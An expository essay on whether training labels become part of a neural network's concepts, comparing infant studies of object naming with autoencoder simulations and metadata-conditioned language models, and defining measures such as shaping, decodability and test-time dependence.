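# Whether training labels become part of a neural network's concepts

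## Labels, representations and the question

Neural networks often learn from labelled examples, such as a photograph paired with the word "dog" or a web page paired with the address of its source. A label here is a category name, tag or instruction that a person or program attaches to a training example. A network may build the label into its internal representation of the thing labelled, or it may represent the label separately and link the two. Both kinds of network can give the same answers, so telling them apart requires examining their internal representations.

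Suppose a learner plays with two unfamiliar wooden toys for equal time over a week. Someone calls the first toy "a tanzer" and refers to the second only as "this". If the learner then sees both toys in silence and responds to them differently, the difference must come from a lasting effect of the name. *Learned Labels Shape Pre‐speech Infants’ Object Representations* (Twomey and Westermann, 2017) reports apparent evidence of such an effect in ten-month-olds, who looked longer at the named toy. Seeing the toy may call up a name that the learner stores separately, or the name may have become one of the toy's features, like its colour, which is now missing when the toy appears in silence.

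Researchers have to infer from an infant's behaviour whether a name has become part of a concept. They can read every internal number in a neural network, and they can also train a second copy without the name.

### Layers, activations and training error

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. It starts from a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Every unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers and passes the result through a fixed function. The second layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on up to the output. In symbols, a layer turns an incoming list *x* into

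*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* hold adjustable numbers, the network's weights, and *f* is the fixed function. The list *h* is the layer's activation vector for that example. Two different photographs will usually produce two different activation vectors, while the weights stay the same for both.

Capelier-Mourguy, Twomey and Westermann, in *Neurocomputational models capture the effect of learned labels*, simulated the two toys in a small network. Ten input units stand for a toy's appearance and eight for its feel. Each toy switches on six of the ten appearance units, and two of those six are common to both toys. The inputs feed a middle layer of fifteen units, which represents each toy as a list of fifteen numbers. The complete model couples two such networks, one that learns fast to model short-term memory and one that learns slowly to model long-term memory. The layers of a large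 language model work on the same principle, with thousands of units each.

Before training, the weights are close to random and the output is useless. Training needs a measure of how bad the output is, called the training error or loss. For a network that assigns probabilities to possible answers, a common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. If the correct answer is "dog", the error is about 1.61 when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, and about 0.11 when it gives 0.9.

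The usual way to reduce the error is gradient descent, which Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, treats as the method shared by image recognition, language modelling and game play. Gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the error, moves the weight a small step that way, and repeats this over many examples. An algorithm called backpropagation carries the calculation from the output back through all the layers, so a label used only at the output can change weights in the first layer.

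An activation vector of fifteen numbers is also a point in a space of fifteen dimensions, and training moves these points. If the points for photographs of dogs end up near one another and away from those for cats, the dog photographs share a pattern of activity that sets them apart, and this pattern is the concept representation. A concept usually spreads over many units, and one unit often takes part in several concepts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that researchers have largely abandoned the idea of a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother.

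Most philosophers require more of a representation than a shared pattern. Millière and Buckner give three conditions from the philosophical literature: the pattern should carry information about the feature, it should influence the network's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and the network should be able to get the feature wrong. The last condition excludes mere physical traces of the input, which cannot be wrong in this way. An image network meets it if a photograph of a wolf activates its "dog" pattern and the network answers "dog" as a result.

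### Three routes into training

The most familiar kind of label is a target label, which the network has to produce. In Rothschild's example, the network receives an image and should output "cat" or "non-cat". It never receives this label as input, and the label affects the weights only through the training error.

Even so, the choice of training labels can change how a network organises its internal representations. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, sorted the photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, into four very broad classes and trained a network to tell them apart. In a standard network trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories, the activation vectors of the four groups overlapped. In the network trained on the four classes, they occupied separate regions. Mehta and Bonner call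 this expected, since separating the groups was the task. The four groups were also present in the 1,000-category network's representations, but those representations were not organised around them.

Language models can have target labels too. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on web pages, each followed by a tag that the model had to predict, such as a score for the page's educational quality. To predict that score well, the model must still have enough information about the page's quality when it reaches the end of the page.

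In other runs the same researchers put the tag in front of the page and left it out of the training error, so the model read the tag but was not trained to produce it. This makes the tag an input label, one that the network receives together with the example. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, did the same with the page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, and computed the error only on the document's words. They give the example of text about Tim Cook, the chief executive of Apple, which may be a joke or a biography. A model that has seen the source can predict the next words better, so gradient descent will strengthen whatever weights let it use the source to do so.

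Image classifiers rarely receive the category name as an input, because it would give away the answer. The toy network allows a small-scale comparison between a name that is also an input and one that is only a target. In one version, Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues added five label units beside the units for appearance and feel, and switched them on only for the named toy. Because this network learns by reproducing its own input, the name is both an input and a target. In a second version, with the same toys, they kept the label units only at the output of the slow-learning half, which made the name purely a target. Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison on a larger scale by moving a tag from one end of a document to the other.

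Training labels can also come from text without anyone attaching them. A language model learns by predicting the words of ordinary text, which is full of category names. As Rothschild explains, the correct word serves as the label, and a program can read it directly from the text. In a sentence that begins "The dog barked", the model has to predict "dog" after "The". The word "dog" then becomes part of the input from which the model has to predict "barked". The same occurrence serves first as a label and then as input, and a model in training meets a common noun in both roles an enormous number of times.

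The nearest equivalent for images is the caption. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from photographs paired with text from the web. One network turns the photograph into a vector and another does the same for the caption. Training pulls matching vectors together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The image network never receives the caption as input, so the caption acts as a training target, though a much richer one than a category name. Mehta and Bonner chose CLIP as a source of broad image categories partly because they expected its training on language to have organized images in a meaningful way.

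### What remains to be removed after training

Researchers cannot isolate a target label's effect by removing the label after training, because the trained network no longer uses it. A classifier computes its output as *f*(*x*; θ), where *x* is the image and θ is all the weights together. The label *y* appears only in the training error, *L*(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*), which is not needed after training. By then, the label's contribution is dispersed through θ, along with the contribution of everything else in the training data. The remaining option is to train another network without the label, or with a different one, and compare the two. All else equal, the difference in what they learn is the label's effect on the representation.

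An input label *c* enters the calculation itself, as *f*(*x*, *c*; θ), so a trained network can process the same document with and without its tag, using the same weights. If the document's activation vectors change, the missing tag caused the change, and the network shows test-time dependence. To imitate the silent test in the toy network, Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues set the five label inputs to zero in the version that had them. The other version had label outputs but no label inputs, so the researchers could only disregard what it produced on those outputs.

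However, leaving out an input label after training does not undo its effect on the weights, which were learned with the label present. A tag might have greatly changed how the network represents documents during training, yet make no difference when it is missing later.

A poor result without the label can also have more than one explanation. Gao and colleagues trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters that always saw the web domain before a document. Tested without the domain, the model averaged 50.3 over ten tasks, against 55.7 for a model trained on plain text. The low score may mean that the model's handling of text had come to rely on the domain, or only that the model had never been trained on documents without one. When the researchers removed the domains for the last tenth of training, the average rose to 56.7. This favours the second explanation, although a tenth of a training run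 is also long enough for a model to learn something new.

Words in ordinary text fall between inputs and labels because they serve as both. An experimenter can delete "dog" from a prompt and see how the activations respond. But editing the prompt can't remove the occasions in training when "dog" was the word to predict, and the same is true of any other target.

Researchers use two tools to look inside a trained network. One is the probe, a small classifier that they train on the network's activation vectors to predict some property of the input, while keeping the network's own weights frozen. The probe's accuracy on new examples measures how well a layer encodes that property. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) used probes to test whether a network that played the board game Hex encoded known patterns of pieces.

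In an ablation, researchers disable part of a trained network, such as a unit or a direction in activation space, to see how the network's behaviour changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) counts an ablation meant to erase a concept as successful if it damages the behaviour that depends on the concept and leaves other behaviour intact.

### Why the difference matters

Developers label data to change a model. Training on those labels may change the information that the model's internal activity encodes and its outputs can draw on, or it may change only the outputs.

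A label can change a model's answers. Gao and colleagues gave one trained model the same commonsense questions under two different web addresses. It scored 53.6 per cent under the address of 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive content, and 60.9 per cent under the address of a trivia site. The weights were the same both times, so the model had learned the same things, and the address changed how much of that learning affected its answers.

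There is also evidence of deeper change. Fan and colleagues probed their models for the topic of a document while leaving the place for the tag empty. The probes did better on models trained with tags in front of the documents than on a model trained without them, so the models' internal activity differed even when no tag was present.

Suppose a developer marks doubtful documents as unreliable before training. If the mark becomes part of how the model represents their contents, it should still have an effect when a user's prompt doesn't include it. If the model stores the contents in the ordinary way and learns the mark as a separate association, the mark works more like a switch, and the model may present the doubtful claims as sound when a prompt omits it. As long as the mark was present, the developer would see the same reassuring behaviour in either case.

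Labels can also make a model worse at some tasks. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, compared models trained with and without tags on artificial text, which they generated from formal grammars so that they knew its hidden properties exactly. The models trained with tags were worse at inferring those properties from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. A plausible explanation is that when a tag supplies a property during training, the network has less need to learn to infer it from a few words.

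## What it means for a label to be part of a concept

Psychologists who study infants have argued since the 1990s about how naming an object affects a child's idea of it. Each of the three main accounts implies a different result when the object appears without its name.

### Three accounts of what a name does

Sloutsky and Fisher proposed in 2004 that a name is one more feature of an object. *Effects of Labelling on Object Perception and Categorisation in Infants* (Capelier-Mourguy, 2019) gives the example of a dog, whose name is a feature just like its four legs, fur and bark. On this view, sharing a name makes two objects more alike, as sharing a colour does. Sloutsky and Fisher's mathematical model compares two objects feature by feature and gives the name extra weight. Suppose two animals match on three of five visible features, a similarity of 0.6. If a shared name counts as two more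 matching features, the similarity rises to five out of seven, or about 0.71.

Sloutsky and Fisher also found such an effect in children aged four and five, who saw a target picture and two others, one of which looked more like the target. When the less similar picture shared the target's name, the children judged it more similar to the target, according to Westermann and Mareschal (2014) in *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization*. Gliozzi and colleagues (2009) took the same view of infants younger than about 12 months in *Labels as Features (Not Names) for Infant Categorization*. Their network learns to group objects without receiving correct answers, and it processes a name like any other feature.

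On this account, a named toy that appears in silence doesn't match the infant's memory of it. Infants tend to look longer at new things, so they should look longer at this toy than at one that never had a name. Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues point out that a change of colour should have a similar effect.

Waxman and Markow argued in 1995 that a name is an invitation to form a category. On their account, the name is a symbol for the category, different in kind from any feature of its members, and it directs the infant's attention to what the members have in common. In their task, as Waxman and Braun (2005) describe it, an experimenter first offered the infant four different toys from one category. According to Capelier-Mourguy, infants of 12 to 13 months could form narrow categories, such as cows, without a name, but formed broad ones, such as animals, only when they heard a name. Waxman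 and Gelman have since defended the account, arguing that even an infant's early words refer to things and are more than associations.

A name could change a concept without becoming part of it. Northwestern University's *Naming guides how 12 month old infants encode and remember objects* (2020) describes an experiment in which the way objects were named changed what infants remembered. The infants mainly encoded what the objects had in common when the whole set had one name, but encoded each object's unique features when each had its own name.

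If the name serves to guide attention during learning, its absence afterwards should make no difference. Capelier-Mourguy, Twomey and Westermann (2016) reasoned this way in *A neurocomputational model of the effect of learned labels*, and counted the infants' longer looking at the named toy as evidence against the symbol account. They later conceded that the account doesn't specify what to expect when an infant sees a single object in silence, which makes the evidence against it rather weak.

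Experiments on how children generalise hidden properties from one object to another don't settle the matter either. *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds’ Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task* reports that infants extended a hidden property to objects with the same noun whether or not they looked alike, as the symbol account predicts. But *Inductive generalization with familiar categories* reports that descriptive labels, which could not convey category membership, influenced four- and five-year-olds about as much as category names did. This suggests that much of a name's effect comes from the similarity that a shared name adds.

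Westermann and Mareschal proposed the third account, known as compound representations, and built a network to demonstrate it. The network received 18 measurements of each object, such as its height, texture and eye separation, and was trained to reproduce them. When they trained it without names, its hidden layer (the layer between input and output) grouped the plane, the bicycle and the eagle, because each has two long, thin protrusions. When they added output units for the names "human", "animal", "vehicle" and "furniture" and trained the network with them, the hidden layer separated the four groups while preserving much of the visual similarity within each.

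Westermann and Mareschal explain that the network must reorganise its representations of objects to produce their names. This makes the representations of two objects with the same name more alike, although the name is never an input feature. When such an object appears in silence, the input is still complete, and the sight of the object evokes the name. Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues suggest that the evoked name could make infants look longer at a familiar named toy. Westermann and Mareschal, however, predict that infants will get used to new members of a named category more quickly and so look at them for less time.

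Even the account's supporters describe it in different ways. In their 2016 paper, Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues wrote that labels have the same status as other features but are "not integrated" within visual representations of objects, and become "closely associated" with them. Two years later, they wrote that labels don't function at the same level as other features, but become "closely integrated" with representations of objects. Capelier-Mourguy's thesis describes the labels as "embedded" in those representations. All three descriptions refer to networks in which the label appears only at the output, so the disagreement may be about wording.

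### Four measurable properties

A researcher can ask four separate questions about a label and a network. We can state them exactly using *h*(*x*; θ), the activation vector of one chosen layer when a network with weights θ receives the example *x*.

Shaping is the difference between the representation learned with a label and the one learned without it, all else equal. The two networks should share their design, starting weights and examples, and researchers compare them on the same new examples. Comparing the activation vectors unit by unit would be misleading, because two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order. A safer comparison uses the distance between the activation vectors of two examples, *x* and *x*′. If this distance is *d*₁ in the labelled network and *d*₀ in the unlabelled one, after rescaling both networks to the same average distance, then

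shaping = average of |*d*₁(*x*, *x*′) − *d*₀(*x*, *x*′)| over all pairs.

This number has to exceed the difference between two unlabelled networks that started from different random weights. Otherwise, it may reflect only chance.

Decodability is how well a probe can read the label from *h*(*x*; θ), measured by its accuracy on new examples compared with chance. For two equally common categories, a probe that is right 95 per cent of the time scores 45 points above chance.

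A network uses the label information in a layer's activity *h* if its output depends on that information. The later layers compute the output from *h* as *g*(*h*). To test for use, an experimenter replaces *h* with *h*⁻, which lacks the label information but is otherwise as close to *h* as possible, and compares *g*(*h*⁻) with *g*(*h*). If the output stays the same, the network didn't use the information at that layer, even if a probe could easily read it.

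Test-time dependence is whether the representation of an example changes when its input label is withheld after training. For an example *x* with the label *c*,

test-time dependence = average distance between *h*(*x*, *c*; θ) and *h*(*x*, ∅; θ),

where ∅ is whatever fills the label's place, such as the zeros in the toy network. Only an input label has such a value.

### Integrated and associated labels

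A label is integrated into a concept when the two share a representation in the network, so that removing one damages the other. A label is associated with a concept when the network stores them separately and links them by a mapping that an experimenter can cut without damaging the concept.

In both cases the label must be decodable and the network must use it, or there is nothing to locate. The cases differ in which outputs depend on the label information. Suppose a network sees photographs of animals and has to name each animal and predict its sound. An experimenter erases the name information at some layer. If the network can no longer name dogs but predicts barking as well as before, the name is associated with the concept at that layer. If its predictions of barking also get worse, the name and the concept share a code.

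However, a shared code could have arisen without the label. Dogs resemble one another, so a network that never saw a name for them will probably still have a pattern of activity common to dogs. A probe could read "dog" from this pattern, and erasing it would also harm the prediction of barking. To show that training made the label part of the concept, researchers need to find that erasure harms this prediction more in the labelled network than in an otherwise identical network trained without the label. A label is therefore integrated through training only if it can be decoded from the network's activity, outputs other than the label use the same code, and training on the label produced that overlap. Test-time dependence on the label can add evidence when the label is an input, but a label used as a training target can be integrated without it.

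An associated label may have shaped the concept during training, even if the network now stores the two separately. Erasing the concept and checking whether the network still produces the label does little to show whether the label was part of the concept or stored separately, because a separately stored label would also fail to appear if nothing were left to trigger it.

These definitions help explain the conflicting descriptions of compound representations. Westermann and Mareschal discuss children with word-finding difficulties, who understand words better than they produce them, and suggest simulating this condition by damaging the connections between the hidden layer and the label units. The network would lose names but keep its concepts, so the label would count as associated.

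But this test is too easy, because any network with separate label outputs would pass it, even if its hidden layer were organised entirely around the labels. A harder test would erase the label information from the hidden layer itself. Doing so would probably also remove some information about the object's appearance, because training with names rearranged the same fifteen units that the network uses to reproduce that appearance. The name has its own outputs but probably shares a code with the concept in the hidden layer, so "associated" and "integrated" can both be fair descriptions.

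### Cases in which the properties come apart

Suppose a network has learned from unnamed photographs, and researchers freeze its weights and train a linear classifier on its activation vectors to answer "dog" or "cat". The classifier may be nearly always right, which makes the label highly decodable. But the label has not shaped the representation, because the network's own weights have not changed. This is a clear case of association, since discarding the classifier leaves the representation unchanged.

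Westermann and Mareschal describe an earlier model of word learning with a similar structure. It had one map for visual objects and another for labels, and learned links between them that left both maps unchanged. They doubt that infants learn this way, because both maps had to be complete before the links could form, and infants are unlikely to acquire a large vocabulary before connecting any word to an object.

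In an image classifier that learns all its weights from labelled photographs, the labels can affect every layer, so shaping may be strong. Test-time dependence is undefined, though, because the names are only targets, as they are in Westermann and Mareschal's network. A silent test of either network therefore couldn't show how deeply the labels had affected it.

Suppose a network receives a photograph together with its label and has to output the label. The simplest solution is to copy the label through a few units and ignore the photograph. The network then scores high on decodability, use and test-time dependence, because a probe can read the label perfectly from those units, the output depends on them, and their activity changes when the label is missing. But it has no concept of a dog. It outputs "dog" for a photograph of a cat with the tag "dog", and does no better than chance on a photograph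 of a dog with no tag. Researchers can detect such copying by probing while the label is absent, as Fan and colleagues did when they left the place for the tag empty.

Finally, any missing input may disturb a network. Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues set both the touch and label inputs to zero in their simulated silent test, because the infants in the laboratory saw only pictures. Each toy was therefore missing its usual touch input, and the named toy was also missing its label. A larger disturbance for the named toy might mean only that more of its usual input was missing.

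A suitable control would withhold something else of about the same size, such as five of the appearance units, and test whether the activation vector moves as far. If it does, the network is sensitive to the label's absence, but the label has no special role. The labels-as-features account predicts roughly this result, since it treats a missing name like a missing colour. Test-time dependence can therefore support that account over one in which the name is stored separately, but it can't show that names are special.

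### Degrees of integration and differences between layers

Integration can be partial. Suppose dogs differ from other animals along one direction in activation space, and the network's code for the word "dog" lies along another, at an angle φ to the first. Erasing the word's direction then leaves a fraction sin φ of the length of the concept's direction. At 90 degrees the concept is untouched, at 30 degrees half its length remains, and at zero degrees nothing does. Real concepts occupy many directions, and losing half the length doesn't necessarily halve performance, so researchers still have to measure the damage in the network's behaviour. Even so, at most angles between zero and 90 degrees, classifying a label as either integrated or associated would be arbitrary.

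The degree of integration may also change with learning. Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues ask whether a network that treats labels as features would gradually rely less on the label inputs and start to work like a compound network. Such a shift would fit earlier work by Sloutsky and colleagues. Capelier-Mourguy reports that children aged four to five in that work responded as if names were features, those aged 11 to 12 treated names more like symbols, and seven- and eight-year-olds were divided. If children change how they use names as they grow, the accounts could describe different stages of development, and evidence for one account in ten-month-olds would not count against another in ten-year-olds.

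The answer can also differ between the layers of one network. A language model first gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on the words around it, so the vectors for a document's words start with no test-time dependence on a source tag. Later layers pass information between words through a mechanism called attention, so this dependence may grow from layer to layer. In an image classifier, early layers may represent edges and colours that many categories share, while the output has a unit for each category name. A claim that a network has integrated a label is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer tested.

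### Surface features and category symbols

More recent evidence from infants suggests that a concept can contain both features and a symbol. In *The nature of label-induced categories*, Pomiechowska, Takács and colleagues (2024) taught nine-month-olds two categories whose members shared no obvious visual feature. An experimenter showed each infant six unfamiliar objects for a minute each, calling three "tacok" and three "bitye", both invented words. The researchers assigned names to the objects at random for each infant, so appearance could not explain the grouping.

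The infants then saw pictures of four of the objects without hearing the names, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Three of the objects came from one category and the fourth came from the other. Each object appeared in a quarter of the pictures, so one category made up three quarters of them. The fourth object would therefore seem rare only if an infant's brain had grouped the objects by name, rather than registering each one individually.

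The researchers looked at the alpha rhythm, a regular fluctuation in electrical activity that tends to weaken more in response to rare events. Over the left side of the head, it weakened more for the rarer category. In the first experiment, 12 of 14 infants showed the effect, though it was statistically significant only towards the front of the head. In a repeat with new infants, 18 of 20 showed it. The researchers excluded another 30 infants, mostly for fussiness or too few clean recordings, and describe exclusions like these as typical of such studies. Fifteen adults who learned the same invented names showed a similar response.

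Pomiechowska and colleagues conclude that the infants' categories contained symbols as well as the features of individual objects. Their experiment gives direct evidence only for a part of the categories that doesn't depend on shared appearance. The evidence for features comes largely from earlier studies, in which infants given one name for several objects encoded what those objects had in common. The order of presentation may also have helped group the objects, because the infants saw all three objects with one name before any with the other. In a further experiment with adults, grouping objects without naming them produced a weaker version of the same effect.

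The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an infant's category is only a set of shared visual features, but it doesn't clearly favour one of the three accounts. A name could be a feature that the infant fills in from memory on seeing the object, or a separate symbol that the object evokes, though the researchers leave open whether any such symbol is a word. They also suggest that learning one name for three objects may have made the infants' representations of those objects permanently more alike, as happens in Westermann and Mareschal's network. These possibilities are compatible, since a name might reshape an object's representation and also have its own code. Evidence for a separate symbol therefore doesn't rule out integration elsewhere in the same system.

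## Infant studies and the first network models of labelled objects

In the "tanzer" experiment, infants tested in silence looked longer at the toy whose name they had heard all week. Small networks can reproduce this result, and modellers decide where the name enters the network, so they can also find out which arrangements produce it. It is harder to say whether the result means the name has become part of the infant's idea of the toy.

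### A week with a named toy

Twomey and Westermann gave the families of 24 ten-month-olds two toys, a pair of castanets and two wooden balls joined by string, with one toy painted red and the other blue. Each infant heard a name for only one of the toys, the castanets for half of the infants and the balls for the other half. Parents played with their child and both toys for about five minutes a day, and the infants heard the name about twice every 15 seconds.

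A week later, each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched photographs of the toys, one at a time and without sound. The toys alternated, each appearing eight times for ten seconds, while an eye tracker recorded where the infant looked. At the start of the test, the odds that a typical infant was looking at the picture at any given moment were about 26 per cent higher for the named toy (coefficient 0.23, p = .0013). Because the researchers had balanced across infants which toy was named, neither shape nor colour can explain the difference.

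The p-value probably makes the result look firmer than it is. The analysis used 89,099 gaze readings, taken 17 milliseconds apart, from only 24 infants. It allowed infants to differ in how much they looked overall, but not in how strongly the name affected them.

It is also unclear how well the infants knew the word. In a final trial they saw both toys side by side and heard "Look! A tanzer!" The named toy's share of their looking rose from 50 to 62 per cent, a rise just short of statistical significance. Twomey and Westermann therefore claim only that the infants had learned a partial link between word and toy.

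The researchers had expected infants who responded more strongly to the word to show a larger difference in the silent test. In the fitted model, the named toy's advantage was instead smaller in infants with a stronger response, and it disappeared in those whose looking had shifted by about 40 percentage points in response to the word. The infants with the strongest response looked longest at the named toy at first, but also lost interest in it fastest.

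Twomey and Westermann leave two explanations open. The toy shown in silence may have failed to match a memory that included its name, or it may have reminded the infant of a separately stored name, which held the infant's attention. The second explanation requires infants to silently name what they see. Earlier work had found that 18-month-olds do this with familiar pictures, but nobody had shown it in ten-month-olds.

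### Simulating the week in an autoencoder

Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with autoencoders, networks that learn to compress their input into a smaller hidden layer and then reproduce it. Because of this compression, a trained autoencoder reproduces familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. Modellers of infant behaviour use the reproduction error as a stand-in for looking time, because they assume that an infant compares what it sees with what it has stored and looks longer when the two differ more.

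Each simulated infant has a short-term memory network with a learning rate of 0.1 and a long-term one with a rate of 0.001, so the same error signal changes the short-term weights a hundred times as much. When a toy appears, each hidden layer receives activity from its own inputs and from the other hidden layer, and both keep updating until they stop changing.

To simulate the week of play, the researchers presented the two toys in alternation, about 2,000 times each. They ran 40 simulated infants for each design, varying the amount of play and how similar the toys felt. Before the silent test, they added random noise to the short-term network's output weights to imitate a night's forgetting. They then presented each toy in eight trials without its label and touch inputs, using the short-term network's error as the looking time. The networks kept learning during the test, so their error fell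 from trial to trial, as the infants' interest did.

In the design with label inputs, both networks had label units. In the output-only design, only the long-term network had them, so the name could affect simulated looking time only through the connections between the hidden layers.

When the label was an input, the error was 0.229 lower for the unnamed toy than for the named one (t = −10.49), against a baseline of 1.432. Error represented looking time, so the simulated infants looked longer at the named toy, as the real ones had. The gap closed over the eight trials. When the label was only an output, naming had no main effect, though the error fell slightly more slowly for the named toy.

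The fuller table in Capelier-Mourguy's thesis includes an estimate for naming in the output-only design. The estimate is 0.065 in the opposite direction, with slightly more error for the unnamed toy. The table gives p < .001, but the chi-squared value beside it, 2.55, corresponds to a p-value of about .11, so the difference may well be due to chance.

Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues conclude that ten-month-olds treat a name as one more feature of an object. The first version of their model, from 2016, gave much less reason to choose between a design where the label is an input and one where it is only an output. It used a single autoencoder with one label unit instead of five. Naming had a statistically significant effect in both the input design (*F* = 64.55) and the output-only design (*F* = 4.18), but even the larger effect explained only about 0.2 per cent of the variation.

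The researchers preferred the input design because it was the only one in which the difference between the toys changed over the trials, and they believed the infants showed the same pattern. When the infant study was published a year later, it reported no reliable change of that kind (p = .18). The later input model also shows this change, and the researchers suggest that noise and the small number of infants may have hidden it in the real data.

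### A worked example

A network with a single hidden unit can show why the two designs behave differently. Suppose a toy has two visual features and a name, each represented by a 1, so the input is (1, 1, 1), with the name last. The hidden unit computes a weighted sum *h* of the three entries, and the network multiplies *h* by the same three weights to produce its output. Weights used in both directions like this are called tied.

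The network reproduces the toy perfectly when each weight is 1/√3. The hidden activity is then *h* = 3/√3 = √3, and each output is √3 × 1/√3 = 1.

In the silent test the input becomes (1, 1, 0). The hidden activity falls to 2/√3, and the output becomes

(2/3, 2/3, 2/3).

Both visual features are still fully present in the input, but the network now reproduces each of them as 2/3. The visual error is

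(1 − 2/3)² + (1 − 2/3)² = 2/9.

The network also partly fills in the missing name, giving it a value of 2/3. A network that had learned the toy without a name would have trained on (1, 1, 0), the same input used in the test, and would make no error.

If the name is only an output, the network receives just the two visual entries. With visual weights of 1/√2, the hidden activity is √2 and the network reproduces both features exactly. A separate weight of 1/√2 from the hidden unit produces the name. In the silent test the input is still (1, 1), so the hidden activity remains √2 and the visual error remains zero.

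However, the name and the appearance also depend on the same hidden unit in this second network. They share a code as fully as in the first network, yet there is no effect in the silent test.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how many units the modeller gives the name. For a toy with *v* active visual units and *m* label units, the same calculation gives a visual error of

*v* × (*m* / (*v* + *m*))².

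With six visual units, as in the simulated toys, one label unit produces an error of about 0.12 and five produce about 1.24. The real models are more complicated and differ in other ways, but the increase from one label unit to five probably explains some of the sharper contrast in the later version.

### From one toy to a category

Most names refer to categories, so Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues also trained the input design on two categories, one named and one not. They created five members of each category by adding random variation to a prototype. The simulated infants learned four members of each category and then saw the fifth without a name. The error was again larger for the named category, by 0.350 (t = −11.99).

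The researchers also measured how far apart the members of each category lay in the long-term network's hidden layer. Early in training, the average distance was about 11 per cent larger in the unnamed category than in the named one, although the gap narrowed later. The name had made the network represent members of its category as more alike, which on its own should make a new member seem more familiar and so shorten the looking time. The researchers argue that the surprise of the missing name outweighed this effect.

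The researchers measured these distances during training, presumably while the label units were active, so the distances don't show whether the members would be equally close together with those units inactive. They also didn't run the output-only design on categories, because it had failed to reproduce the infants' behaviour with single toys.

Westermann and Mareschal used a network that had names only as outputs, and predicted shorter looking times for new members of a named category. The network learned from 208 objects in 26 everyday categories, such as dogs, ships and chairs. They trained one version without names and another in which each object was paired with its name in about half of its presentations. For both versions, the training objects included two rabbits, and the test used six new ones. The version trained with names needed fewer presentations to bring its error on the new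 rabbits below a fixed threshold.

Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the training material. Their own two categories were already separate, whereas Westermann and Mareschal's were broad and overlapped, so there was a lot for names to reorganise.

Whether the label is an input must also matter. Westermann and Mareschal's network had no label input, so showing it rabbits in silence could not have the same effect. Leaving out half of the names, as they did, therefore differs from label dropout in large models, which withholds a label from the input.

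If a label is an input, leaving it out of half the training trials greatly weakens the effect of testing in silence. For example, if the one-unit network trains equally often on (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), the best tied weights favour the visual entries, and the visual error in silence falls from 2/9 (about 0.22) to about 0.04.

The infants' week of play was closer to this mixed training than to the simulation, in which the name accompanied every presentation of the named toy. The infants heard a word every seven or eight seconds, so they had plenty of time to look at a toy in silence. Seeing the named toy in silence should therefore have been less novel to them than to the simulated infants.

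The labels-as-features account has yielded opposite predictions for what seems the obvious test, an experiment on infants with named and unnamed categories. Twomey and Westermann proposed such an experiment in 2017, and Capelier-Mourguy's thesis describes one as still under way in 2019. Twomey and Westermann reasoned that a shared name makes the members of a category more alike, so infants should look longer at the *unnamed* category. A year later, the network that implemented the same account predicted longer looking at the named one. Either result would fit some version of the account, depending on whether the greater similarity or the missing name has the larger effect.

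### From a changed response to an integrated label

The argument that the infants' looking shows an integrated name has five steps:

1. On average, the two toys differed only in whether they had a name.
2. Infants looked longer at the named toy in silence, so hearing the name had a lasting effect.
3. They looked longer because the toy did not match what they had stored.
4. Only the name was missing, so the name was part of what they had stored.
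5. The name and the toy's appearance therefore share a representation.

The balanced design supports the first step, and the looking times support the second, subject to the doubts about the statistics. The step from longer looking to a mismatch is much weaker, because an infant could also look longer at a toy because it reminds them of its name. In that case, the infant would find nothing missing from the pictured toy, which would have an association that the other toy lacks.

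The failure of the output-only model does not necessarily count against this explanation. That model also learns to produce the name when it receives the toy, but it has no way to turn an active name into longer looking. Its looking time is the short-term network's error in reproducing the toy, and that network has no label units in this design, so a strongly active name in the long-term network would not by itself raise the error. The simulation therefore tests two assumptions together, that the name is an output and that looking time follows reproduction error, and the failure could be due to the second.

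Capelier-Mourguy's later work gives some reason to doubt that second assumption. In an experiment in his thesis, 15-month-olds learned named categories without looking at the objects any differently from infants in a control group. He concludes that looking time reflects how infants attend to an object as they explore it and is not a direct measure of learning.

Even if a mismatch did cause the longer looking, the name could still be stored separately. An infant that has learned to expect a word when it sees a toy may be surprised by silence, whether or not learning the word changed its memory of how the toy looks.

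Gliozzi and colleagues' model is a self-organising map, a grid of units. Each unit stores a list of numbers in the same form as the input, which includes the object's label. When the model receives an object, the unit whose list is closest to the input responds most strongly. The model then shifts the lists of that unit and its neighbours towards the input, so nearby units come to represent similar objects.

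Gliozzi and colleagues used the map to reproduce an experiment in which ten-month-olds formed categories. Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues think it might also reproduce the longer looking at the named toy, though they haven't tested this.

A unit in such a map that stores (1, 1, 1) and receives (1, 1, 0) has a mismatch of 1 on the name and none on the visual entries. If looking time followed the total mismatch, the map would also predict longer looking at the named toy, even though the missing name would leave the stored appearance intact. In the autoencoder, the missing name makes the reproduction of the toy's appearance worse. Researchers can distinguish these cases in a network by measuring the visual error separately, but an infant's looking time is only one number.

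Another objection is that the simulation's results could come from the wiring alone. In the input design, silence changes the named toy's input more than the other's, so one would expect a larger error for the named toy. In the output-only design, silence changes both inputs equally, so one would expect no difference.

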